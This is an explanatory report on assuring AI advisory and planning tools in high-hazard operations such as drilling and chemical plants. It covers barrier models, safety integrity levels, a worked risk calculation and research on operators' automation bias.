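# AI Advisory and Planning Systems in High-Hazard Operations: Assurance Without Established Standards

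## What advisory and planning systems do in a hazardous operation

Oil platforms, chemical plants, nuclear stations, pipelines, ships and aircraft are high-hazard operations because a failure in one of them can cause a major accident, such as an explosion, a toxic release or the loss of a vessel. The people who run them increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) for advice and planning but make the decisions themselves. An advisory system analyses data and gives people information or recommendations. A planning system helps them schedule or sequence work that could cause an accident, such as drilling a well or moving a heavy load over pipework full of gas. Assurance here means justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that such a system is safe enough for a stated use.

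Oil & Gas Journal's *Artificial intelligence increases drilling efficiency, certainty* describes a tool that runs its models continuously on data from the rig while the crew drills. A monitor in the doghouse, the small cabin on the drill floor, displays warnings hours before a risky situation develops, along with suggested actions. The driller can enter feedback for retraining the models. The developers can add modules for other events, such as kicks, if there is enough historical data to train on. A kick is an unplanned flow of oil, gas or water from the rock into the well, and it becomes a blowout if the crew fails to control it.

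The advisory system cannot open or close a valve, but a driller who has come to rely on it may drill on through the early signs of a kick because no warning appears, or may follow a suggestion that suits most wells but not this one. The worst events are also rare, so there are few examples for the system to learn from. JPT's *BP Optimizing on the Go Using Automated Drilling Through MPD* reports that early-kick-detection algorithms at the oil company BP are about 90% accurate. That single figure combines missed kicks with false alarms, even though a missed kick can kill people and a false alarm mostly wastes time.

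### Major accidents, barriers and the bow-tie

In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (2025), Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen use the definition of a major accident in Norwegian offshore law: an acute incident, such as a major spill, fire or explosion, that immediately or later leads to several serious injuries or deaths, serious environmental harm or the loss of major financial assets. All three work on safety technology at the Norwegian oil company Equinor.

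Companies guard against such accidents with barriers, which are technical, operational or organisational measures that prevent an accident or limit its consequences. Examples include a relief valve and an operator's trained response to an alarm. Norwegian regulation is based on the premise that failures will occur however good the design, so it requires that no single fault be enough to cause a disaster.

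Engineers often draw the barriers in a bow-tie diagram. The unwanted event, here a kick, goes in the middle. The threats that could cause it, such as drilling fluid too light to hold back the pressure in the rock, go on the left, and the line from each threat to the event crosses the barriers that should stop it. Lines on the right lead from the event to its possible outcomes. The barriers on these lines keep a kick from becoming a blowout. The crew notices the inflow and closes the blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves that seals the well.

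DNV, a Norwegian risk-management company, drew a bow-tie diagram for AI itself in a study for Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024, *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence*). The event in the middle is an unsafe operational condition caused by bad data or a bad command from an AI-based system. The threats include training data that leave out rare situations, poor sensor data, a model that is out of date because conditions have changed, ordinary programming errors and sabotage. The preventive barriers include regular re-testing, checks on incoming data and comparison with a second tool that works in a different way. The barriers on the right-hand side are manual override, control functions separate from the AI, safety functions that shut the process down, and restrictions that keep people out of the danger area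 if everything else fails.

Override, separate control and shutdown all depend on someone or something detecting the unsafe condition in time, by means independent of the system that caused it. An override that runs on the same hardware as the AI does not count as independent. Markussen and colleagues expect detection to be the main challenge in using AI safely in many cases. An AI model in a situation outside its training may not raise an alarm.

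Another preventive barrier they list is keeping AI advisory so that people stay involved in critical decisions. This offers real protection, but the barrier is then a person's judgement, which the AI's advice directly influences.

Ringstad and colleagues also place AI elsewhere in the diagram. An application that shuts down equipment by itself is a technical part of a barrier. Applications that monitor the condition of barriers across a plant, or help control-room operators diagnose the plant during a flood of alarms, affect how well barriers work without being barriers themselves. Advisory systems can raise or lower accident risk, mostly in this indirect way.

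### Five classes of system, and a gap in the standards

Markussen and colleagues call a programmable system "safety-related" if its failure could contribute to a major accident, and they sort these systems into five classes. The table gives an example of each.

| Class | What it does | Example | Standards and guidance DNV names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety system | Detects a dangerous condition and brings the process to a safe state | Emergency shutdown | NORSOK S-001, IEC 61508, IEC 61511, Offshore Norway guideline 070, ISO 13702, ISO 13849 |
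| Control and monitoring system | Controls and regulates a process automatically | Process control on a platform | NORSOK P-002, NORSOK I-001, NORSOK I-002, ISO 10418 |
| Advisory system | Analyses data and informs or recommends | The driller's warning tool | Few established standards |
| Planning system | Helps people plan operations or maintenance with accident potential | Planning a series of crane lifts | Few established standards |
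| Condition monitoring system | Tracks equipment data to detect faults and predict failures | Vibration monitoring on a compressor | DNV-RP-A204, ISO 13374 |

IEC and ISO are international standards bodies, and NORSOK is the Norwegian petroleum industry's series of standards. DNV-RP-A204 is a DNV recommended practice on digital twins, which are running computer models of real equipment.

General guidance on AI exists, including DNV's recommended practice for AI-enabled systems, DNV-RP-0671. But in late 2024, Markussen and colleagues could find no standard or guideline written specifically for the safe use of AI in the petroleum industry. They also observe that the requirements for verifying and validating software outside safety systems are not particularly strict, least of all for advisory systems.

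The gap matters more because AI is arriving unevenly across the five classes. DNV expects companies to keep AI out of safety systems in the near future, because the burden of proof there is so heavy, and to adopt it early for advice on operations and maintenance. AI is therefore spreading first in the uses where engineers have the least to check it against.

A second division, which cuts across the classes, is whether a system is time-critical, meaning that it serves tasks that need action within a limited time. Advisory systems can be either, and the time limit depends on the operation. At TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, the automation company Honeywell has piloted a control-room adviser on a delayed coking unit, which breaks down the heaviest residue of crude oil. Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* reports that the tool was meant to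 predict disturbances in the steam supply, because operators had too little time to switch off non-critical equipment once trouble began. According to Honeywell's figures, in Oil & Gas Journal's *TotalEnergies Port Arthur complex expands use of AI-assisted technology*, the tool forecast five events, on average 12 minutes ahead of an alarm. Five events cannot establish how often the tool would miss one, but they give a sense of the time available, which is long enough to act on the advice and rather short for checking it another way.

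A single system can also belong to more than one class. Ocean Energy Resources' *BOP reliability with new AI-driven solution* (2025) describes a tool that the drilling contractor Seadrill uses on several drillships to predict when blowout preventers, the last major barrier against a blowout, need maintenance. The tool is a condition monitoring system because it tracks equipment data, and an advisory system because its dashboards support decisions. If a manager sets the maintenance calendar by its forecasts, it also acts as a planning system. The same software can therefore need more or less assurance depending on how people use its output.

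### How engineers grade a safety function

Advisory systems are not held to the strict requirements that apply to safety functions. A safety function is one protective task that a safety system performs, such as closing the inlet valve when pressure in a vessel passes a set limit. It brings about a safe state, in which the hazard can no longer grow. For much process equipment, the safe state is shut down and depressurised. Some operations cannot be made safe by shutting down. A drilling rig that holds its position with thrusters, or keeps its balance by pumping ballast water, cannot simply switch those systems off, so it needs a second, independent means of control.

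IEC 61508, the cross-industry standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a function that is rarely needed, each level corresponds to a range of probabilities that it will fail when needed. The risk reduction factor (RRF) is the number by which a barrier divides the frequency of an accident, and it equals the inverse of its probability of failure when needed.

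| Grade | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The arithmetic is short:

accident frequency = frequency of the dangerous condition ÷ RRF

Suppose a vessel reaches a dangerous pressure once every ten years. With a SIL 2 function, the vessel bursts once every 1,000 to 10,000 years.

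Markussen and colleagues report that the standards recommend claiming an RRF of no more than 10 for a barrier that a human must activate. If a person replaced the automatic function, the same vessel would then burst once in a hundred years. Engineers must also assume that a function that controls a safety-critical process and has no SIL will have a dangerous undetected fault more often than once in ten years. If a plant relies only on ordinary control software and an alert operator, its engineers can therefore claim no better than about one accident a century from such faults, which is poor for an event that could kill everyone on a platform.

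An advisory system has no safety integrity level (SIL), but it can change the figures for functions that have one. Markussen and colleagues give the example of a company that uses continuous data analysis to argue for testing equipment less often. A shutdown valve, for instance, may sit open for years with faults that stay hidden until somebody tests it. If hidden faults arise at a steady rate λ and the crew tests the valve at intervals of T, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly λT/2. With λ at 0.012 a year and a yearly test, that probability is 0.006, which is in the SIL 2 band. Testing every two years instead raises it to 0.012, which is in the SIL 1 band, even though the valve and its certificate haven't changed. The monitoring may make up the difference if it reveals the hidden faults, but the company would have to demonstrate that it does.

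### The kinds of AI involved

Most of the AI in these systems is machine learning on numerical data, which is much older and simpler than the chatbots people now associate with the term.

In predictive maintenance, engineers match past sensor readings, such as vibration, temperature and pressure, with maintenance reports and failure records. A machine-learning model fitted to this history identifies patterns that preceded breakdowns. It then uses live readings to estimate whether and when a similar failure will occur, and some tools also propose a maintenance date. The method requires data on past failures, which are rare in well-run plants.

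Anomaly detection partly overcomes the shortage of fault examples by fitting a model to the pattern of normal operation and flagging departures from it. However, a flagged reading may be harmless, and the model misses slow deterioration that stays within the normal range.

Planning systems usually work by optimisation. The software generates many candidate plans and ranks them by goals such as cost or time, within constraints that engineers have set. Bloomberg Tax's *BP Puts AI at Heart of Efforts to Boost Performance* (2025) describes a BP well-design tool that runs thousands of scenarios for a well's path through the rock and cuts the job from months to days. Equinor (2026) reports that AI planning for the third phase of its Johan Sverdrup field found a solution that no one had considered, which saved the partners USD 12 million. The novelty of such a plan is a slight drawback for safety,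 because no one has experience with it. If a hazard is missing from the constraints, the software will not count it against any plan.

Hybrid models combine learning from data with the laws of physics. A drilling model may use a geological description of the rock together with real-time measurements from the well, which lets engineers check the output against a physical account. DNV's broad definition of AI also includes rule-based programs, whose conditions people write by hand. These programs often run alongside the learned models.

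Large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text, are the newest of these systems. Some US nuclear plants use them to search and draft documents. DNV expects companies to use them for technical specifications, work procedures and test procedures, and a flawed procedure can contribute to an accident, just as a missed warning can.

### Present use

Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), of Havtil, have followed the Norwegian petroleum industry's digital projects through audits and meetings since 2018. The AI they have seen includes image recognition for corrosion, condition-based maintenance, production optimisation, well planning and automated crane operations. Most of it helps operators or engineers make decisions. Some systems, such as automated drilling, have begun to control parts of a process under human supervision, but there are few examples of AI working without any human surveillance.

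A broader study, *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), collected examples of AI use for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The researchers asked HSE staff to record the uses they knew of, and between August and November 2024 they ran an anonymous online survey of seven open questions, mostly through LinkedIn. They excluded 47 of the 294 entries as duplicates, wish lists or otherwise invalid, including some that only complained about AI. The remaining 247 use cases covered 14 sectors, and 150 of them came from the survey.

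The researchers sorted the free-text answers with software that converts each description into a string of numbers and assigns it to the category whose description is closest. In a check on 100 entries, the software put 84% in the right broad category, give or take about 7 percentage points. Health and safety management made up 25.9% of the use cases, control of plant and equipment 21.0%, and monitoring of workers 16.2%. A third fitted none of the categories and went into "Other". Among the narrower categories, the most common use was generating health and safety documents such as risk assessments, at 25.1%. Predictive maintenance made up 3.6%, or about nine entries.

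In one database entry, for example, a company that uses the language model GPT-4 to draft safety documents reported accuracy of over 90%, named over-reliance as a risk, and said it limited the tool to low-risk tasks under human oversight. The entry's assurance field contains "N/A".

The respondents were self-selected and described their own systems, though some knew little about the underlying technology. Chambers and colleagues state that the sample does not represent British industry. Logistics, construction and manufacturing supplied the most cases. The survey is good evidence that people in many sectors already use AI to write safety documents, but it is a poor guide to how much AI is used on offshore platforms or in refineries. The 3.6% figure for predictive maintenance could be especially misleading.

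A count of use cases would list Equinor's monitoring of rotating machines as a single entry, though it covers more than 700 machines, including pumps, compressors and turbines. The company collects data from 24,000 sensors across all its facilities and uses AI to predict failures and maintenance needs. Equinor values the monitoring at USD 120 million since 2020, out of more than USD 330 million from AI in its industrial processes, and describes most of the AI it applies to operational data as "traditional" machine learning. It has identified over a hundred further uses. The company also credits the monitoring with better safety, which is plausible because catching a failure early may prevent a sudden shutdown, but the benefits it quantifies are financial.

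Accident figures are harder to find. In Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, principal engineer Elisabeth Lootz said in 2025 that companies had not yet reported any AI-related incidents to the regulator. Nobody had drawn up criteria for reporting them, and Lootz had seen no systematic reporting inside the companies. If a driller misses a kick because a monitor showed no warning, investigators may well record it as human error.

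## How assuring advice differs from assuring a safety system

Safety standards developed around devices with one narrow job. A guide to IEC 61508 (IEC, 2004) describes a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which a worker lifts to clean the blade. The safety device's entire function is to cut power to the motor and apply the brake if anyone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, so that the blade stops within one second. It must do this to SIL 2. An inspector could quickly check everything except the SIL with a ruler and a stopwatch.

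Nobody can specify the job of an advisory system (an adviser, for short) so completely. The right output of a driller's warning tool depends on the rock, the fluid, the equipment and what the crew did an hour ago. A requirement such as "warn of kicks early enough to act" states the purpose but doesn't give a tester a list of correct answers. Markussen and colleagues point out that engineers often cannot tell whether a software specification is complete, because they cannot foresee every situation that will arise in service.

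The blade guard also has a safe state to fall back on. If a wire breaks, a well-designed guard stops the blade, which interrupts production but hurts nobody. The designers of an advisory system have no harmless default output to build in, even if the process itself has a safe state. A crew that is used to warnings will take silence as reassurance, and crews would soon ignore a tool that recommended shutdown whenever its data looked odd.

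How often the plant needs the function matters too. Under HSE's guidance on control systems, engineers state reliability as a probability of failure on demand for functions needed less than once a year, and as a rate of dangerous failures per hour for functions needed more often. An adviser that refreshes its recommendations every minute is in constant use, and each refresh could put something dangerous on the screen. Yet the crew may need its most important output only once in several years. A kick warning, for example, is rarely needed even though the program runs all day, so months of smooth running are weak evidence that the warning will work.

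A shutdown valve usually fails dangerously by doing nothing. An advisory system can fail that way too, but people notice a blank screen. A worse failure is a complete, well-presented recommendation that is wrong, such as a drilling-fluid density that is slightly too low, shown in the usual place with the usual units. Markussen and colleagues note that language models can aggravate this problem, since realistic wording may incline people to agree with a plan when they should be examining it. A tester can see at once that a valve has not moved, but has to know the right answer, or at least recognise a dangerous one, to find a bad recommendation.

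The last difference is that advice depends on its user. The guard's reliability depends on a switch, a circuit, a motor and a brake, and engineers can test all four without the worker. Advice has no effect until somebody acts on it, so assurance has to cover the tool and its user together. Suppose, for illustration, that a driller working alone misses one kick in 10 and a warning tool misses one in 5. If the driller watches the gauges as carefully as before, and the tool's misses are independent of the driller's, together they miss one in 50. If the driller starts waiting for the tool's warning, they miss one in 5, which is worse than having no tool. The software is identical in both cases, so testing it alone would not show whether the tool had made drilling safer.

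### A strict process in place of a failure probability

For hardware, engineers can calculate SIL bands because valves and sensors fail at random, at rates that manufacturers and plants record. Software doesn't wear out, but a defect may be present from the first day and cause a failure only years later, when a particular combination of inputs arrives. To calculate the probability of that failure, engineers would need to know how many serious defects remain and how often the triggering inputs will occur. Markussen and colleagues report that there is no agreed method for calculating either.

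Testing cannot fill the gap, because there are usually far too many possible combinations and sequences of inputs to try. Experience in service helps a little. The number of defects tends to fall if developers fix them and change nothing else, but the software may still receive a combination of inputs that it has never processed before. Even on the generous assumption that dangerous faults occur at a constant rate, it takes about 30 years of fault-free running to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one every ten years, and few companies will run one version of a machine-learning model for that long.

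Safety standards get around the problem by regulating how software is developed. IEC 61508 and related standards prescribe strict methods for risk analysis, specification, design, coding and checking. The methods become stricter as the SIL rises, and they also apply to the operating system and communication software. If a developer follows them, engineers treat the probability of a dangerous software failure as negligible compared with that of random hardware failure and leave it out of the calculation. Markussen and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification is open to criticism, but safety standards across industries use it because there is no better alternative. When a supplier gives an automatic shutdown a failure probability of 0.005, that number covers the sensors, electronics and valve, but the only assurance for the code is evidence that it was developed properly.

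The draft third edition keeps this approach. BSI, Britain's national standards body, released the software part for comment as *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*. In it, the techniques a developer must use depend on the required "systematic capability", meaning the degree of confidence that the software is free of built-in errors.

Learned models fit badly into a top-down process in which people state what the system must do, break that into smaller requirements, write code for each one and check every step against the step before. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from a British engineering institution, describes machine learning as working in the opposite direction, extracting its parameters from data. A reviewer could read every line of a neural network's program and learn almost nothing about what it will recommend, because its behaviour comes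 from numbers that training fitted to past examples. If those examples left out a type of rock, the omission would not appear as an error in the code.

IET adds that safety arguments have traditionally relied on proving that a system is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, and that it operates safely across all its functions. Determinism is probably the smaller obstacle, since many models behave quite repeatably once engineers stop training them, though some do not. Proving safety across all functions is harder because nobody has listed what the functions are. Retraining adds to the work because it can change the output in situations unrelated to the reason for retraining. IET concludes that developers will need "alternative safety arguments", and that no consensus yet exists on what these should contain.

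Outside the SIL regime, suppliers are fairly free to choose the hardware, operating system and development method, and to decide how much checking to do beyond testing. Advisory systems fall outside the regime, and companies have an argument for keeping them there.

### The argument for lighter assurance

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The tool takes no action.
2. A competent person decides.
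3. Independent barriers catch what the person misses.
4. So ordinary software quality is enough.

This position is reasonable and resembles how the petroleum industry already treats its control systems. The software that runs a process day to day needs no SIL in that industry because separate barriers protect against its failure. If software that moves valves doesn't need a SIL, it would be odd to require one for software that only makes suggestions. Strict assurance could also keep useful tools out of control rooms, and an operator with no warning is not obviously safer than one with an imperfect warning.

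#### "The tool takes no action"

In 2004, IEC's examples of safety-related systems included emergency shutdown in a chemical plant, railway signalling and "an information-based decision support tool where erroneous results affect safety". IEC also counted the critical actions of a human operator as part of such a system. On a plain reading, the standard has covered advisory systems whose errors can injure people for more than twenty years.

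A defender can answer that IEC defines "safety-related" more narrowly than DNV did for its five classes. IEC uses the term for a system that must perform some function to keep risk at an accepted level. If a well's assessed risk is acceptable without counting the warning tool, the tool performs no safety function, however useful the driller finds it.

That answer holds as long as the risk assessment matches what people do, but people can come to rely more on a tool without anybody reopening the assessment. Markussen and colleagues observe that systems once considered merely advisory have become more critical as companies base more of their decisions on software that analyses large amounts of data. A tool can also affect safety without performing a safety function. HSE expects designers to consider how often an ordinary system will fail if its failures can place extra demands on a safety system.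 An adviser that steers a process closer to its limits, for instance to save energy, can place extra demands on the safety system even when its advice is always correct.

The strict reading also has a practical weakness. BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the draft of the standard's general part, states that a person can form part of a safety-related system but does not consider human factors in detail. A company that applied the standard to its advisory system would therefore find little in it about the person reading the advice. The new edition does not settle the matter for AI either, since IEC describes its additions on AI as a clarification of scope with references to outside guidance.

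An adviser cannot cause an accident alone, but that premise is not enough to support the argument, because an adviser can still increase how often something else has to prevent an accident.

#### "A competent person decides"

HSE takes 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator relied on as a barrier in a well-designed system will fail to act correctly when needed, which matches the maximum risk reduction factor of 10. It allows 0.01 at best, and only for sites that have taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and that keep these under review.

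If a company claims that an operator's response to an alarm reduces risk more than tenfold, HSE treats the alarm and the operator together as a safety-related system that needs SIL 1 or SIL 2. HSE also repeats the conditions in EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems. The alarm should normally be independent of the process control system and remain in view while it is active, and the written response to it should be simple, obvious and invariant. An adviser designed to change its recommendations with the circumstances cannot meet the requirement for an invariant response, so a company cannot justify the larger risk reduction by giving its operators a cleverer adviser.

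Even the factor of 10 depends on the operator having some reason to act. A model working outside the conditions it was trained on may raise no alarm, because the program is still running, the sensors are reporting and the arithmetic is correct. The operator has to notice that the advice doesn't suit the situation, which even a competent operator can't do without seeing the evidence.

Markussen and colleagues argue that deep knowledge of the process is the most useful competence here, and in most cases far more useful than knowledge of how the algorithm works. A driller who understands wells can recognise a strange recommendation without knowing what a neural network is. But they add that even an expert may miss small deviations, which are dangerous in a process that already runs close to its limits.

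Operators have always worked with fallible advice. Manuals contain errors, colleagues misremember and gauges stick, so a good operator weighs one source against another. But when an adviser is good, operators tend to stop treating it as one source among several. *AI on the fast track*, by the regulator Havtil, cites research showing that users become less able to understand and monitor a system as it grows more capable and complex. Havtil's *AI and risk in Norway's petroleum industry* records that companies use AI as decision support, with people keeping "a hand on the wheel", and warns that a supervisor's attention may wander or that the "truth" on the screen may cloud judgement. Markussen and colleagues doubt that such operators can always serve as an independent barrier. A company that claims the full factor of 10 is assuming that its own people don't accept bad advice, though experiments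 are needed to show how often people do.

#### "Independent barriers catch what the person misses"

The argument depends mostly on this premise. Markussen and colleagues describe four strategies that industries use to keep faulty software from causing an accident. The table applies these strategies to bad advice, with separate rows for shutdown by a machine and by a person because a company has to prove very different things for each.

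| Strategy | What happens after bad advice | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Independent control function | The operator restores the process with controls that the adviser does not affect | The operator notices in time and can use the controls |
| Independent safety function, automatic | A trip shuts the process down when its own sensors pass a limit | The danger shows up in something the trip measures |
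| Independent safety function, manual | The operator shuts the process down | The operator notices in time |
| Operational restrictions | The accident happens, but people are outside the danger zone | The restrictions are in force before anyone suspects a problem |
| High-integrity development | Dangerous output is very rare to begin with | The developer can meet the strict process requirements |

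High-integrity development is normal for critical systems in aircraft, cars and trains. It is by far the most demanding of the four strategies, and suppliers usually have to spread its cost over many identical products. The Norwegian offshore industry has little experience of it and relies on combinations of the other three.

In the two rows where the operator must notice, the barrier is the same person already counted in the previous premise. A manual shutdown button gives that person a way to act but not a second chance to notice. Markussen and colleagues discuss advisers directly under the heading of independent control. The technical separation is good, since the control system has its own sensors and the operator can use it to undo the damage. But if the control system raises no alarm, recovery depends entirely on how well the operator understands the process. A company that credits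 the operator with a factor of 10 for questioning the advice and another 10 for pressing the button has probably counted one person twice.

Only the automatic trip works without a person first suspecting that something is wrong. A pressure trip activates at its set limit whether the pressure rose because of a bad recommendation, a stuck valve or a tired operator. If a few measured quantities fully describe the safe region of a process, trips on those quantities protect against any advice, including advice that nobody foresaw. Many dangers have no such quantity. A trip cannot detect that a crane plan takes a load over live pipework, or that a maintenance crew is about to open the wrong section of pipe.

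Barriers can also fail together, which engineers call common-cause failure. If the adviser, the control-room display and the trip all read the same faulty pressure transmitter, the advice will be wrong, the display will show the same error, and the trip will not activate. Markussen and colleagues warn that process measurements may therefore not be independent evidence, and that shared software can have the same effect. HSE recommends diverse technology, construction, manufacturers or software, and asks designers to consider shared power supplies, cable routes and maintenance staff.

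Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, illustrates how much a risk estimate can depend on assuming that barriers fail independently. Chemical engineers commonly estimate risk by layer of protection analysis, multiplying the frequency of a starting event by the failure probability of each independent barrier. For a vessel that separates gas from liquid, Wen assumed failure probabilities of 0.01 for ordinary control, 0.1 for the operator's intervention, 0.01 for the automatic safety system and 0.01 for manual shutdown. The product is one in ten million. Wen then modelled the same vessel as a Bayesian network, a probability model in which one event can change the chances of another. The estimate rose to between 8 and 110 in a million, roughly 80 to 1,100 times as high.

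Part of that gap comes from Wen's more pessimistic figures for components and human error, so it doesn't measure dependence alone. Also, most of what Wen calls AI is conventional control equipment. But Wen distrusts the simple product because the human action depends on the machine's failure, and that reason applies at least as strongly to advisers. The operator steps in only after something has gone wrong, and whatever went wrong may also have distorted what the operator sees.

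### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. A chemical plant uses an adviser that recommends feed rates, cooling and the order in which operators should transfer liquids between tanks. The company tolerates an accident of this kind no more than once in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year. Norwegian regulations require companies to set such a limit but let them choose the number.

The adviser has no SIL, so the calculation starts from the limit Markussen and colleagues report for control functions without one, which is one dangerous undetected fault every 10 years, or 0.1 a year. HSE's limit for systems that are not safety-related is nearly the same, at 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour, or about 0.09 in a year of continuous running. Both limits concern control systems, so applying them to an adviser is an assumption, but there is no obvious reason to give advice more credit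 than control.

The sum is then:

accident frequency = frequency of dangerous advice × probability that the operator misses it × probability that the trip fails

If the feed rate is too high, the reactor begins to overheat. The operator has a separate temperature gauge, so the full risk reduction factor of 10 applies, and the operator misses the problem 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year. An automatic trip with its own sensor should then cut the feed, but it fails with probability 0.005. The accident frequency is therefore 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005 a year, or one accident in 20,000 years, which is half the company's limit.

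The same adviser could also recommend the wrong transfer, sending a liquid into a tank whose contents react with it to give off a toxic gas. The reactor's temperature trip has no connection to that tank, so its risk reduction factor no longer applies. The operator can still check the tank's contents against a paper log, and the accident frequency is 0.01 a year. If the plant no longer keeps that log and the only record of each tank's contents is on the adviser's own screen, the operator has no independent record to check against. The risk reduction factor for the operator's check falls from 10 to 1, and the accident frequency rises to 0.1 a year.

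| Situation | Dangerous advice per year | Operator misses it | Trip fails | Accidents per year | One accident in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator has separate information, trip senses the danger | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 20,000 years |
| Operator has only the adviser, trip senses the danger | 0.1 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| Operator has separate information, trip cannot sense the danger | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 years |
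| Operator has only the adviser, trip cannot sense the danger | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 years |

The frequency differs by a factor of 2,000 between the top and bottom rows, though the software is the same in all four rows.

Real advisers produce a mixture of errors, and most of the risk comes from those that at least one barrier cannot catch. Suppose the trip can sense 95% of the dangerous errors and the operator has separate information about all of them. The frequency is then 0.1 × 0.1 × (0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05), or about 0.00055 a year, which is eleven times the figure for full coverage and well over the company's limit. Nearly all of it comes from the 5% that the trip cannot sense. A shared sensor has a similar effect. If one dangerous recommendation in a hundred stems from a faulty transmitter that also feeds the operator's display and the trip, neither barrier stops those cases, and they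 alone contribute 0.001 a year.

The starting figure of 0.1 is also questionable, because it is the most credit that engineers may claim and nobody has measured it for this adviser. A tool that makes 20 recommendations a day makes 7,300 a year, so 0.1 a year means one dangerous recommendation in 73,000. A learned model could easily do worse. At one dangerous recommendation a year, the figure in even the best-protected row of the table rises to 0.0005, five times the company's limit.

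The sum counts the accidents the adviser adds but not those it prevents. Suppose that the operators, working without it, get the plant into a dangerous condition 0.3 times a year, and that the adviser halves this. Where there is no trip, the operators catch nine in ten of those conditions anyway, so the adviser prevents 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015 accidents a year. If they can also catch nine in ten of its mistakes, it adds 0.01 accidents a year, and the plant is slightly safer with it. If they can catch none of its mistakes, it adds 0.1, and the plant is much more dangerous. Whether the adviser does more good than harm depends at least as much on independent detection of its mistakes as on its accuracy.

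### Where the argument holds

The argument for lighter assurance covers advice on feed rates and cooling in this plant, and much everyday optimisation elsewhere. In these uses, a bad recommendation affects a quantity that an automatic trip measures with its own sensor, and the operators have instruments that don't depend on the adviser. The company doesn't need a SIL for the adviser, but it does need evidence that dangerous advice is about as rare as it assumes, and that the adviser doesn't push the process to the trip's limits so often that the trip's own failures become a significant risk. Honeywell's tool at the Port Arthur refinery could qualify for lighter assurance because it gave its warnings ahead of an existing alarm. If it misses a disturbance, the operators are no worse off than before they had it, provided they haven't dropped any precautions since.

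Kick warnings are a harder case, where neither ordinary software quality nor a general assurance that a human remains in charge is enough. The driller has flow gauges and can close the blowout preventer, but if closing it depends on a person's decision, the company can claim at most the factor of 10 for it. On the illustrative figures, this gives 0.01 a year while the driller keeps watching the gauges, rising towards 0.1 if the driller starts waiting for the tool's warning instead.

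The argument fails for advice whose errors no trip can detect and no operator can check independently. This includes advice on the tank transfers once the log is gone. It also includes lifting plans, well designs and isolation procedures, unless somebody checks them against information that didn't come from the planning software. The argument also doesn't cover advice about the barriers themselves, because a recommendation to test a trip less often can change the 0.005 on which the calculation relies.

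A company in this position can add the missing detection, and Markussen and colleagues urge the industry to explore automating it. They note that introducing an adviser may require a plant to replace a manual shutdown with an automatic one, with new sensors and more advanced logic, so the largest cost of a cheap advisory tool may be the safety system it requires. Keeping people out of the danger zone is often the simplest way to protect them, but it doesn't protect the plant or the sea. If neither is possible, the company would have to either develop the adviser to a high level of integrity, which is currently very hard for a learned model, or not use it for that decision.

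## How people use automated advice

A company that relies on an operator to catch an advisory system's mistakes can claim a risk reduction factor of at most 10. A factor of 10 still assumes that the operator stops nine of every ten dangerous recommendations, and few experiments have directly measured how often operators do this. Most researchers have measured how fast people work with automation, how busy they feel and how well they follow what is going on, and much of the automation they tested is older than machine learning.

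### What can go wrong

Suppose the adviser in the worked example's chemical plant reads a temperature sensor that has drifted low. The adviser recommends a higher feed rate while the reactor is already overheating. The operator has a separate gauge that shows the true temperature.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. For example, an operator might see a gauge reading that contradicts the AI adviser's recommendation to raise the feed, but assume the adviser is right and raise it anyway. Automation bias also includes errors of omission, such as leaving a hot reactor alone because the adviser has flagged nothing.

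Over-reliance is the broader habit of trusting a tool more than its record justifies. An operator who stopped reading the gauge months ago is over-relying on the tool even on days when all its advice is right. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, as when an operator ignores a correct warning after a week of false alarms.

An operator who has lost situation awareness cannot say how hot the reactor is or where its temperature is heading, because the advisory system has been keeping track. Researchers describe such a person as "out of the loop". With loss of skill, the operator knows that the reactor is too hot and that the advice is wrong, but has not cooled it by hand for two years and does it badly.

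Loss of manual skill and failure to check automated advice need different remedies. An operator who has forgotten how to cool the reactor needs manual practice rather than a second gauge, but that practice will not help one who never looks at the gauge. The two problems also tend to occur together. Markussen and colleagues describe how an operator who is out of the loop when automation fails has to work out the state of the plant while recovering it, under a very high workload. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that people skip independent checks most often when their attention is already stretched. In a control room, that is usually when something has gone wrong.

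### How often experts accept wrong advice

One of the few direct counts of automation bias comes from medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers checked whether each answer fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times. The AI's advice corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and overturned a correct judgement in the other 38. The researchers give the rate of automation bias as about 7% (38 of 560).

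Engineers need to know what share of the wrong recommendations people accepted. That share must be higher than 7%, because the 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so nobody could have been misled. If wrong advice had contradicted a correct judgement in 200 of the assessments, for instance, the rate would be 19%. Time pressure did not change the 7% figure but made the errors larger, though the sample was so small that the researchers reported only descriptive statistics.

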